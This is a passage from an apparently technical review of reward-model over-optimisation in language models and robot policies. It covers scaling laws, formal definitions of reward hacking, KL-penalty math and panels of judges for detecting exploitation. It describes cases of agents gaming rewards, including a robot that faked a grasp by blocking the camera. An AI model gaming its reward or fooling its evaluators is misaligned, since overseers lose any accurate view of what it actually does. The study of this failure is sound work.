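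The best-of-$n$ formula is better supported than the PPO formula. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then checked its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. They chose the PPO formula from several candidates because it fitted and extrapolated best, and they note that it probably fails close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

They connect the two coefficients with different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy score equals the true quality plus independent noise, and the quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then only 1 point better than average, on average. True quality still rises with the proxy score, so this kind of noise can flatten the gold curve but cannot turn it downwards.

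Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mostly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. A proxy trained on ordinary answers may learn that longer is better and keep rewarding length even when the answers become absurdly long. Gao and colleagues interpret $\beta$ mainly as a measure of this second error. In the PPO runs, larger proxies had a lower $\beta$, while $\alpha$ stayed about constant. In the example, reducing $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raise its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

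A policy with six billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Only two sizes were tested, so this is weak evidence that the reward model, rather than the size of the policy, determines how far the policy can safely move from its starting point.

The safe distance also depends on the training method. PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for a similar gain. A policy can drift without affecting either reward, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal. Developers who find a safe limit for a token policy trained with PPO therefore can't simply apply it to a flow policy trained differently. A KL penalty also didn't improve the gold score that PPO reached at a given distance.

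### How the safe distance depends on the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found that training proxies on more comparisons gave better gold scores, and that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. They found no simple formula for this effect, but *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one.

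In their mathematical model, every possible answer has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The policy may move at most $K$ nats from its starting point, and it knows the true rewards only through $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers. The average true gain $\Delta$ then obeys

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

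The two terms inside the minimum reflect separate limits. A policy that can move only $K$ nats cannot concentrate on the best answers sharply enough to gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The comparisons also cover at most $2M$ answers and give the policy no information about the rest. Even with a perfect ranking of these answers, the policy can do no better than choose the best relevant one, and the maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number. Once $K$ exceeds $\ln(1+2pM)$, letting the policy move further gives it no more information about which answers are better.

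With $p = 1$, 600 comparisons support a useful distance of 7.1 nats and 300,000 support 13.3. Each doubling of the data adds about 0.7 nats. Using 500 times as much data less than doubles the useful distance and raises the ceiling on the gain from $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$. These figures illustrate the bound and are not recommended settings, since $p$ is a stylised quantity that nobody can determine from a real dataset.

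Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on language models. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy using best-of-$n$ sampling, and by reweighting a fixed pool of answers as ideal training with a KL penalty would, without training any policies. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that this optimisation could reach on new prompts.

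For the smallest proxy, a straight-line fit to $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 99.0% for $\ln M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. The evidence for slow, logarithmic growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence for taking the square root of the logarithm. The experiment tested the height of the peak, so the advice to let the KL budget grow like the logarithm of the number of comparisons rests mainly on the theory. The theory explains why gains run out, but not why the true outcome then falls.

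If more comparisons of the same kind allow so little extra distance, it may be better to collect new ones from the policy as it changes. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that dividing the same distance into $k$ rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, would add $\beta d \ln k$ to the gold score. In the worked example at $d = 7.39$, two rounds would raise the gain from 0 to 2.56. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that the coefficients stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up.

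### Reward hacking, forgetting and unstable training

Many authors use "reward hacking" for much the same thing as over-optimisation. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition that is far broader. Write $J(\pi)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

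$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

In other words, some change of policy improves the score and makes the result worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, the proxy and true rewards are a hackable pair. Cleaning the attic alone earns 1 proxy point and 1 true point, while cleaning the other two rooms earns 0 proxy points and 2 true points. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, as long as the robot either always or never cleans a given room.

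This second proxy also fails if the robot may act at random. A robot that cleans the attic on 60% of days and does nothing else earns 0.6 under both the proxy and the true reward. One that cleans the attic on 50% of days and the kitchen every day earns 0.5 under the proxy but 1.5 under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all policies that may act at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant.

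Practically every learned reward is therefore hackable, so the label is nearly useless for sorting good reward models from bad ones. Hackability concerns what could happen among all the policies under consideration, whereas over-optimisation occurs in a particular training run. A hackable reward may do no harm if training stops before the policy reaches the region where the learned and true rewards disagree. Skalse and colleagues leave open when limited optimisation is safe, and Gao and colleagues' curves give a partial empirical answer. That answer may not hold in every setting, because Skalse and colleagues also point to experiments in which the true reward collapsed abruptly instead of declining smoothly.

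A badly written reward is a different fault from an error in a learned reward model. Skalse and colleagues mention a boat-racing agent that went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course. The game's hand-coded reward counted the bonuses correctly, but the designers had chosen the wrong thing to count. The two curves can look just like those of an over-optimised reward model, and Gao and colleagues treat both faults as cases of one wider problem. However, more training data may correct a learned reward, while someone has to rewrite the formula of a hand-coded one.

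A policy can also get worse without exploiting an error in the reward. For example, fine-tuning on one task can make it forget skills from pretraining, as happened to OpenAI's Minecraft agent VPT. One test for distinguishing forgetting from reward exploitation is to score rollouts of the skill that got worse with the reward model. If the scores are low, the reward model already penalises the failure, so forgetting is the more likely explanation. High scores mean that training may have been rewarding the failure.

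Unstable training is easier to recognise than over-optimisation because the proxy reward drops along with the true reward. In Schulman and colleagues' runs without clipping, for instance, the score on the training reward itself ended up below a random policy's.

### A grasp that was not a grasp

In 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on a preference model learned from people's choices between pairs of short clips. One robot was supposed to grasp objects, but it instead placed its manipulator between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping (OpenAI, *Learning from human preferences*, 2017).

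The reward model may have made no mistake in this case. It was trained to predict which clip people would prefer, and people preferred the illusion. If the same people judged the finished policy through the same camera, their approval would rise along with the proxy reward, and the two curves would show no sign of failure. Fresh comparisons would not have helped either, because the system was already collecting them throughout training.

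This is still over-optimisation, because the designers wanted the robot to hold the object and it didn't. The measure of the true outcome must not share the weakness that the policy exploits. In a simulator, a program can check whether the fingers touch the object and whether it rises with them. On a real robot, a second camera might be enough. OpenAI addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

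In their gold-model experiment, Gao and colleagues studied the mismatch between a proxy and the labels it learned from. They cite this robot as an example of a further mismatch, between the labels and what people actually want. Their experiment cannot detect that mismatch because it treats the gold model's labels as correct by definition.

### A shortcut that may be harmless

Conversely, Li and colleagues' policy that pushed a can to the pot instead of lifting it looks suspicious but may be acceptable. They call this behaviour "pushcut", short for a push-driven shortcut, and also saw it in tasks that required placing one object to the left or right of another.

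Success on the can task rose from 28.1% to 61.2%. Li and colleagues present the behaviour as a discovery and compare it to the new reasoning patterns that reinforcement learning has produced in language models.

If the designers only wanted the can beside the pot, this is not over-optimisation, because the outcome they wanted became more common. If they wanted the can carried there, the policy has acquired a fault, even though the success check measured the can's position correctly. The fault would come from a hand-written reward that omitted a requirement, as with the racing boat, and not from a learned reward model.

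The case also shows that KL divergence from the starting policy can't establish over-optimisation by itself. Switching from grasping to pushing adds the same divergence whether or not pushing is acceptable. Li and colleagues had removed the KL penalty from GRPO, partly because it might prevent a policy from exploring new behaviour.

Whether pushcut counts as a success or a fault depends on what the designers meant by the task. They should write this down before training, because someone who decides afterwards can call almost any surprising behaviour an exploit or an insight.

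### Measuring it without a perfect judge

A real robot has no gold reward model to supply the true outcome. Wan and colleagues propose a panel of reward models that took no part in training. At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy), the panel scores the same rollouts as the reward model used for training. Developers can then report what fraction of the rollouts accepted by the training model the panel rejects. They can also compare how much the policy has gained by each measure:

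$$\text{share of the gain confirmed} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the panel confirms the whole gain and 0 that it confirms none of it. If the proxy reward has risen, a negative ratio means that the policy got worse in the panel's judgement. Suppose the average scores, all on a scale from 0 to 1, are these:

| Checkpoint | Training reward model | Panel |
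|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Middle | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Final | 0.90 | 0.40 |

By the middle of training, the proxy reward has risen by 0.40 and the panel score by 0.10, a ratio of 0.25. Over the whole run, the gains are 0.50 and 0.05, a ratio of 0.10. This ratio is low but still positive, even though the policy gets worse in the second half, when the proxy reward rises by 0.10 and the panel score falls by 0.05, a ratio of −0.5. It is therefore worth computing the ratio for each stretch of training as well as for the whole run.

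The ratio can be noisy over short stretches, so Wan and colleagues want both differences reported alongside it. If the proxy reward has risen by only 0.02, random variation of 0.03 in the panel score can move the ratio by 1.5 in either direction. The scores also have to be comparable. One robot reward model may output a grade from 1 to 5 and another a fraction of progress, and a panel whose scores vary little will make any gain look small. Developers could first check how far apart each model scores known successes and known failures.

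The evidence that such a panel can detect over-optimisation comes from language models. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o-mini, a weak checker, supplied the reward by comparing each answer with a list of criteria. Three much stronger models from different companies formed the panel. At regular intervals during training, the researchers took the criteria that the weak checker had newly begun to credit and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.

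With a stronger checker as the reward, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and did not trend upwards. A separate medical benchmark supported the panel's verdict. With the weak checker as the reward, the benchmark score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

However, all the judges on a panel can make the same mistake. Even with the stronger checker, judges using the list of criteria preferred the fine-tuned model, while judges asked for an overall verdict without the list preferred the original. Fine-tuning had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the list did not adequately cover those faults. Robot reward models may also share blind spots. All three models tested by Tian and colleagues gave high scores to the robot that knocked a lid into a bowl it was supposed to avoid, so a panel of those three would have approved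 the behaviour. A panel watching through the 2017 robot's camera might also have accepted the false grasp.

People therefore still need to label some rollouts, preferably with a better view than the reward model had. Wan and colleagues recommend labelling rollouts from the first and last checkpoints in the same way and comparing the reward model's error on each set. A higher error at the last checkpoint indicates that training has moved the policy towards behaviour the model misjudges. The sample cannot be very small. With 50 rollouts per checkpoint and a success rate near 50%, the difference between two checkpoints has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so a fall from 60% to 50% could easily be due to chance.

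Few robotics groups have made measurements of this kind. In a September 2026 survey, Wan and colleagues found no shared benchmark that measures how easily a policy can exploit different robot reward models, although the simulators and training code needed to build one are public.

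## Why fine-tuning turns reward errors into behaviour

Fine-tuning can make a robot's mistake more common even when the reward model scores that mistake below a success. The mistake only has to score better than most of what the robot did before. This follows from calculating the policy that training with a KL penalty would reach if it ran to completion.

### The policy that training aims for

Write $\tau$ for a rollout, $r(\tau)$ for its score from the reward model and $\pi_0$ for the pretrained policy, which serves as the reference. Training with a KL penalty maximises

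$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[r(\tau)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\beta$ is the price of each nat of divergence. At $\beta = 0.2$, moving one nat away from the pretrained policy pays off only if it raises the average score by more than 0.2.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derived the best policy for this objective while studying language models. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, give a short proof for whole trajectories. Writing out the KL divergence puts both terms under a single average:

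$$J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{\pi(\tau)}\right].$$

The numerator is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to 1. Dividing it by its sum $Z$ gives a proper distribution $\pi^\star$, and the objective becomes

$$\pi^\star(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^\star).$$

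The first term of $J$ is the same for every policy. The second is zero when $\pi = \pi^\star$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^\star$ is the optimum. Each rollout's probability under $\pi^\star$ is its original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1.

At $\beta = 0.2$, a rollout that scores 0.2 more than another becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to it, even if the higher score is wrong. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the pretrained policy as the prior and the score as the evidence. In these terms, a false positive is misleading evidence that the update gives full weight. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy keeps only the highest-scoring rollouts. Training without a KL penalty would in theory end at the same point, although real runs usually stop long before it.

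The formula is exact if a robot's actions fully determine what happens. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, points out that when outcomes also depend on chance, the formula makes lucky outcomes more likely, which no policy can do. For example, fine-tuning can change how often a robot tries a risky grasp, but not how often a cup slips during that grasp.

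### Which behaviours become more common

Adding up the probabilities of all rollouts in a class $c$, such as all wrong-object failures, gives the share of that class after optimisation:

$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}\mid c]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]}.$$

When optimisation is weak, $\beta$ is large and $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, so

$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left(1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right),$$

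where $\bar r_c$ is the class's mean reward and $\bar r$ the mean over all of the initial policy's rollouts. Under weak optimisation, a class therefore grows exactly when its mean reward exceeds the overall mean. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved this rule for language models to explain why training on human preferences can make them agree more often with users' false beliefs. Luo and colleagues later tested it on robots.

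In an invented example, a pretrained policy opens the requested drawer in 20% of rollouts, opens the wrong drawer in 10% and fails in some other way in 70%. The reward model gives these outcomes 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, so it ranks the right drawer above the wrong one. But because most rollouts are low-scoring failures, the mean reward is 0.27, and opening either drawer scores above it.

At $\beta = 0.2$ the multipliers $e^{r/\beta}$ are about 33.1, 20.1 and 1.6. Multiplying them by the initial shares gives 6.62, 2.01 and 1.15, which add up to 9.79. After rescaling, the robot opens the right drawer in about 68% of rollouts, opens the wrong one in 21%, and fails in other ways in 12%. Success has more than tripled, but the robot also opens the wrong drawer twice as often as before.

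In this case, further optimisation would help by reducing the share of wrong-drawer rollouts, because they score 0.6, just below the new policy's average of 0.61. At $\beta = 0.05$, their share is down to 6%.

But suppose that half of the wrong-drawer rollouts score 0.9 and the other half 0.3, perhaps because the camera has a clearer view of some than of others. Their mean is still 0.6, so the rule for weak optimisation makes the same prediction. Under strong optimisation the result is very different:

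| $\beta$ | Right drawer (wrong drawer always scores 0.6) | Wrong drawer (always scores 0.6) | Right drawer (wrong drawer scores 0.9 or 0.3) | Wrong drawer (scores 0.9 or 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 21% | 53% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 84% | 15% | 35% | 65% |
| 0.05 | 94% | 6% | 7% | 93% |

With split scores, success rises to about 53% and then collapses, leaving the robot worse than before fine-tuning. Meanwhile the average score rises from 0.27 to 0.89, compared with 0.69 when every wrong-drawer rollout scores 0.6. Anyone choosing a policy by score alone would pick the one that nearly always opens the wrong drawer. As Shapira and colleagues also note, rare but very high scores can reverse what the averages predict, because the exponential gives them more and more weight.

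*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains such reversals geometrically. It represents each policy as a point recording how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Average reward is a linear function of this point, so the proxy reward and the true reward each have a fixed direction of steepest increase. Moving in the proxy's direction can raise both at first. Eventually the point reaches the boundary of what policies can do and must move along it, and the true reward may then fall. In the drawer example, the boundary exists because the shares add up to 100%. The shares of right and wrong drawers can both grow by replacing other failures, but once no other failures remain, one share can grow only if the other shrinks.

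### The argument and its premises

These calculations are part of a more general argument that fine-tuning passes a reward model's errors on to the robot. It has four premises:

1. The reward model gives undeservedly high scores to some rollouts that the policy could produce.
2. The pretrained policy already produces some of these rollouts, or can learn to.
3. Training makes them more frequent.
4. Nobody corrects the reward while training runs.

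If all four are true, errors in the reward become errors in behaviour. But none of them is true in every training run, and each can be false for a different reason.

### Rare errors and the theorem of Fluri and colleagues

Robot reward models give high scores to failures, and even an accurate model's remaining errors can matter. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved that low error on the training data does not guarantee low regret after optimisation. Regret is the true reward a policy loses compared with the best possible policy.

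For example, suppose the correct scores are 0.7 for a success and 0.1 for a failure, and the policy succeeds in 20% of rollouts before fine-tuning. The reward model scores 999 in 1,000 of these rollouts correctly, but the remaining one is a failure that it scores 1.0. A test on 512 rollouts would have a 60% chance of missing this error. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy succeeds in 90% of rollouts and makes the overrated mistake in 9%. At $\beta = 0.05$, it succeeds in only 33% and makes that mistake in 67%.

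Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive a limit on this effect in their theory of language-model training. If $D$ is the distribution of the reward model's training data and the inputs themselves do not change, then

$$\big|\text{average error after training}\big| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim D}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(\tau)}{D(\tau)}\right)^2\right]}\times\text{root-mean-square error on } D.$$

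The first factor grows as the policy concentrates on rollouts that were rare in the data. If the data in the example came from the pretrained policy, the root-mean-square error is 0.028, but the first factor at $\beta = 0.05$ is 21. The bound is then 0.60, and the average score overstates the policy's quality by 0.60.

For kinds of rollout that are missing from the data, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no protection. A low test error is still useful, as RoboReward's correlation between accuracy and final success suggests, but it mostly reflects behaviour that was common in the test. Developers would do better to look for the highest-scoring failures among the policy's own rollouts than to average over all errors.

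### How pretraining determines which errors are within reach

The optimum rescales each rollout's existing probability, so a rollout with probability zero stays at zero. Neural networks rarely assign exactly zero, but a policy can only be rewarded for what it tries. A policy that opens the wrong drawer in 10% of rollouts will make that error almost as soon as training starts. If a trick that fools the camera has a one-in-a-million chance per rollout, 25,000 rollouts have only a 2.5% chance of producing it even once, unless it becomes more likely during training.

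Demonstrations can also contain reward hacking. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (*Countdown-Code*, 2026) found that language models learned reward hacking from supervised fine-tuning when as little as 1% of the examples contained it, and that it resurfaced during reinforcement learning. The experiment did not involve robots, but robot demonstrations also contain careless work, so something similar seems possible there.

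Pretraining matters just as much for finding the correct behaviour. *Venture* (2026), on fine-tuning a VLA on several tasks, notes that the pretrained policy often succeeds on some tasks and almost never on others. If the reward model accepts a common failure as success on a task where the policy almost never succeeds, almost every attempt it rewards will be that failure.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained on a simulated nut-assembly task using only scores from a general-purpose VLM. The VLM often gave false positives by signalling success too early, so the predicted reward rose during training even though the policy never completed the task.

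A policy can also learn errors that it never made before fine-tuning. A progress score gives partial credit, so each small move towards a final position that the reward overrates can earn slightly more than the last. A success-only reward gives no credit for these intermediate moves, which makes both correct solutions and some exploits harder to find.

How quickly training responds to an error depends on how widely the reward scores vary. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved for language models that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the variance of the reward under the initial policy. Training can therefore be very slow even when the reward model ranks every answer correctly, if it gives the likely answers nearly equal scores.

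In the drawer example, the variance is 0.068 at the start. If only right-drawer and wrong-drawer rollouts remained, in a ratio of two to one, the variance would fall to 0.002 and the minimum time in the bound would be about three times as long, other things being equal. This suggests that fine-tuning quickly replaces clumsy failures with drawer openings of both kinds, and only slowly shifts the policy towards the right drawer. A run that stops early could easily miss that slower shift.

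### Whether training favours the errors

Training doesn't amplify every error in a reward model. Under weak optimisation, a wrongly scored behaviour becomes rarer if its score is below the policy's average. With a reward of 1 or 0, the optimal policy also keeps accepted rollouts in their original proportions. In the earlier example, the robot places a toy on a towel in 10% of rollouts and holds it above the towel in 30%, and the reward model accepts both. Very strong optimisation raises these shares to 25% and 75%, so failures still make up three quarters of the accepted rollouts.

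Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested whether training preserves the mix of correct and wrong answers among those a checker accepts. They trained a tiny transformer on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer per problem. Before reinforcement learning, an average of 12.8% of the accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same one, the share ended at 16.0% on average, with individual runs ranging from 2% to 56%. With the learning rate tripled, it rose by an average of 60 percentage points.

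The difference arises because all the problems share network weights. Training on a problem whose reward accepts a wrong answer makes that answer more likely on all of them, while training on a problem whose reward rejects it makes it less likely. When Li, Pandey and Chen gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems sharing the wrong answer no longer had an effect.

A VLA also uses one network for many tasks. By analogy, a reward model that accepts hovering objects on nearly every task should be more dangerous than one that accepts them on a single task, even if both produce the same total number of false positives. Developers who can correct only some of a reward model's errors should probably start with those that recur across tasks.

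Gradient-based training also favours behaviours that are already common. In a simple version, if two behaviours earn the same reward, the more frequent one becomes even more frequent relative to the other, whereas the ideal optimum would preserve their ratio. The robot that hovers three times as often as it places the toy could therefore shift further towards hovering.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves a more extreme result for REINFORCE, the simple method that PPO and GRPO build on. The paper constructs a case in which the initial policy gives the best response at least one time in six. During training, the average reward rises at every step, yet the best response becomes exponentially rare before it recovers. This happens even with exact gradients and with a KL penalty. The probability of a common, fairly good response can grow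 faster than that of a rarer, better one, because the gradient for each response is proportional to how often the policy already produces it.

This is an artificial worst case, but it shows that training can displace correct behaviour even when the reward model ranks it highest. The closed formula therefore predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size or timing, and it may get even the direction wrong when two behaviours have nearly equal scores.

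### Correcting the reward during training

If people label rollouts from the policy as it changes, the reward model can learn that opening the wrong drawer is a failure. If that outcome's score drops from 0.6 to 0.1, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.2$ opens the right drawer in 83% of rollouts, up from 68% without the correction, and the wrong one in 2%, down from 21%.

RECAP comes close to this arrangement because people label every rollout, but people can't correct faults they don't see, such as OpenAI's false grasp. Most reward models stay fixed during training to avoid this much labelling.

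Raising the KL penalty limits useful changes in behaviour along with harmful ones, and it leaves the reward uncorrected. With the original scores and $\beta = 1$, the wrong-drawer rate rises only from 10% to 13%, but the success rate also rises only from 20% to 30%.

### Small changes over a long task

In the drawer example at $\beta = 0.2$, with a reward of 0.6 for every wrong-drawer rollout, the optimum is 0.76 nats from the pretrained policy, or less than 0.01 nats per step over an 80-step rollout. Even the policy that opens the wrong drawer 93% of the time is only 2.7 nats away, or about 0.03 per step. Someone comparing it with the pretrained policy one action at a time might see hardly any difference.

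A formula from Hwang and colleagues shows how the change builds up. They define a value for each state $s$,

$$V(s) = \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{(\text{reward still to come})/\beta}\mid s\big].$$

If the whole reward arrives at the end, each earlier step multiplies the relative probability of a rollout by $e^{V(s_t)-V(s_{t-1})}$. In the example, $V$ is 2.28 at the start and 3.0 once the robot is certain to open the wrong drawer. The difference of 0.72 gives a factor of about 2.05, which is why the wrong-drawer rate doubles. If $V$ rises evenly over the ten steps in which the arm swings towards that drawer, each step contributes a factor of only 1.07.

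Small changes at each step also compound when a behaviour requires every step to go as planned. If each of 80 steps has a 97% chance of going as planned, the whole sequence works 9% of the time. At 99% per step, it works 45% of the time. This is why reinforcement learning can improve long tasks so much with small adjustments, but such adjustments can also make an agent much more likely to complete a long sequence of movements towards the wrong object. A limit on the change per step that seems strict on a short task may therefore allow a large change in outcomes on a longer one.

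### Does a good initial policy avoid the problem?

Reweighting rollouts to raise success from 20% to 95% requires a divergence of at least 1.34 nats, whereas going from 95% to 99% requires only 0.02. This partly supports the objection that a well-pretrained robot needs too little optimisation for reward errors to matter.

A good initial policy also raises the average score that an error must exceed to become more common. Suppose the policy opens the right drawer in 95% of rollouts, opens the wrong one in 1% and fails in other ways in 4%, with scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1. The mean is now 0.675, so wrong-drawer rollouts score below average and become rarer from the start. Shapira and colleagues also show that the change in a behaviour's frequency is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its initial frequency. Weak optimisation therefore does little to amplify a mistake that the initial policy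 almost never makes.

These advantages are much weaker when a failure scores higher than a genuine success. Suppose the same policy opens the wrong drawer in only 0.5% of rollouts, and that these rollouts score 0.9 while all other failures score 0.1. At $\beta = 0.2$ the wrong-drawer rate rises to 1.4%. At $\beta = 0.05$ it reaches 22%, and success falls from 95% to 78%.

The objection therefore holds for robots that start out good and stop training early. But many VLAs start well short of the reliability they need, so developers may keep optimising after most low-scoring failures have disappeared. At that stage, gains in score come increasingly from small differences between rollouts that already score well. If the reward model ranks those rollouts incorrectly, further training can raise the score without improving the robot.

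## Agents that improved on learned rewards and agents that exploited them

Some embodied agents trained on learned rewards have become much better at their tasks, while others have learned only to score well. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) describes one clear early success, in which DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team trained an agent to follow instructions and answer questions in a simulated 3D house.

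### A reward built from marks of progress

The agent controlled one character in the house. A person controlled another and set tasks such as "Take the tissue roll and put it on the bathtub". The policy had 71 million parameters and first learned by behaviour cloning from recordings of two people playing this game. People then played with the cloned agent. Raters watched the recordings from the agent's viewpoint and marked moments when it came closer to its goal or made a mistake. Their guidelines listed picking up the wrong object and knocking things over as mistakes. The raters made 5.1 million marks on about 365,000 five-minute episodes. In some recordings, a second person took over when the agent failed, so the data contained both mistakes and their corrections.

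Whole episodes were hard to compare because each had its own room, tasks and conversation. Abramson and colleagues therefore compared moments within the same episode. Their reward model outputs a utility $U(x_{\le t})$ for everything the agent has seen and heard up to time $t$. If all the marks between $t$ and a later time $t'$ are positive, training minimises

$$-\ln \sigma\big(U(x_{\le t'}) - U(x_{\le t})\big),$$

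which is the Bradley-Terry loss with the later moment as the preferred one. If all the marks are negative, the two moments swap places. Training skips pairs with mixed marks between them, and discourages any change in utility where there are no marks. The reward at each step is the change in utility:

$$r_t = U(x_{\le t+1}) - U(x_{\le t}).$$

If the utility rises from 1.0 to 1.8 when the agent picks up the tissue roll, the agent earns a reward of 0.8, which it loses if dropping the roll brings the utility back to 1.0. Before discounting, the rewards of an episode add up to the final utility minus the initial utility, so an agent can't build up reward by repeatedly picking something up and dropping it.

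### Reinforcement learning mixed with imitation

Reinforcement learning needs far more practice than people could provide in live interaction, so Abramson and colleagues recreated the room from a recorded episode and replayed the human player's words and movements while the agent acted freely. The replayed player could not respond to the agent, so the agent could not learn real conversation this way.

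Training started from the cloned agent, and every batch combined reinforcement learning with more behaviour cloning on the human recordings. For movement, the cloning loss had a weight of 1 and the reinforcement learning loss had a weight of 0.5. For language, the weights were 5 and 0.1 respectively. The team also applied a KL penalty, but only to the part of the policy that decided when to speak, because they found it unnecessary elsewhere.

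The reward model's score rose throughout training, by about as much on held-out episodes as on training episodes. To test whether the agent had really improved, the team used hand-written checks that never supplied reward. On a task of placing one object next to another, the success rate from cloning alone levelled off after about 700,000 updates, and adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled it. In the main test, people gave the agent live instructions for five minutes and judged whether it had carried out each one. It succeeded 89% of the time, which was 93% of the human success rate in the same role.

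Another agent trained directly on the hand-written checks for six tasks. It did well on those tasks but poorly on instructions that people had invented to challenge agents. The checks were exact but covered only a small part of what people ask for, so the learned reward was the better training signal despite its errors.

### Retraining the reward model on the new agent

The team then ran two rounds on one type of instruction, building a tower. They collected 55,000 episodes with the cloned agent, trained a reward model on them, and trained a new agent with it. They next collected 66,000 episodes with that agent, retrained the reward model on both sets, and trained another agent. Human raters scored each agent higher than the one before, and the second-round agent scored higher than people did.

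Abramson and colleagues call such reward models "local" because they are useful only for judging behaviour close to that of the current policy. The second round added labels for behaviour that had appeared only after reinforcement learning, but it also more than doubled the amount of data. The researchers did not compare the result with a reward model trained on the same number of episodes from the cloned agent alone, so the benefit may have come partly from having more labels.

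Several other features of the design may have limited exploitation. Continued cloning kept pulling the policy towards human behaviour, including on movements where the reward model might have been wrong. The second-round agent started again from the cloned weights, so it did not directly inherit any odd habits from the first round. The reward model's training data included many real failures by the cloned agent, as well as artificial ones that the team made by replacing an episode's instruction or the agent's words with those from another episode. The team did not remove these features one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered most.

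The live test was also less likely to miss the same failures as the reward model, because the raters had watched from the agent's viewpoint, while the live judges controlled their own character and could look from other angles. The judges would have more easily noticed a trick like OpenAI's false grasp, which looked real from one camera angle. Both groups could still have overlooked the same kinds of careless work.

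The team acknowledges that rewarding every step forward may teach an agent to avoid moves that a longer plan requires. Raters may mark such a move as a mistake, for example taking an object out of a box to reach another, and the agent is trained on their marks.

### RoboReward and human rewards on a real arm

Lee and colleagues tested the larger RoboReward model on a real WidowX robot arm. The policy was a diffusion policy pretrained on a large set of demonstrations from this type of robot. They fine-tuned it with DSRL, which adjusts only the policy's starting noise. Each run lasted 6,000 steps, or at least 86 attempts, and each attempt received a single score at the end. The score came from RoboReward, from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, or from a person who gave 1 for success and 0 for failure. Neither task was in RoboReward's training data. The success rates over 20 test trials per task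 were these:

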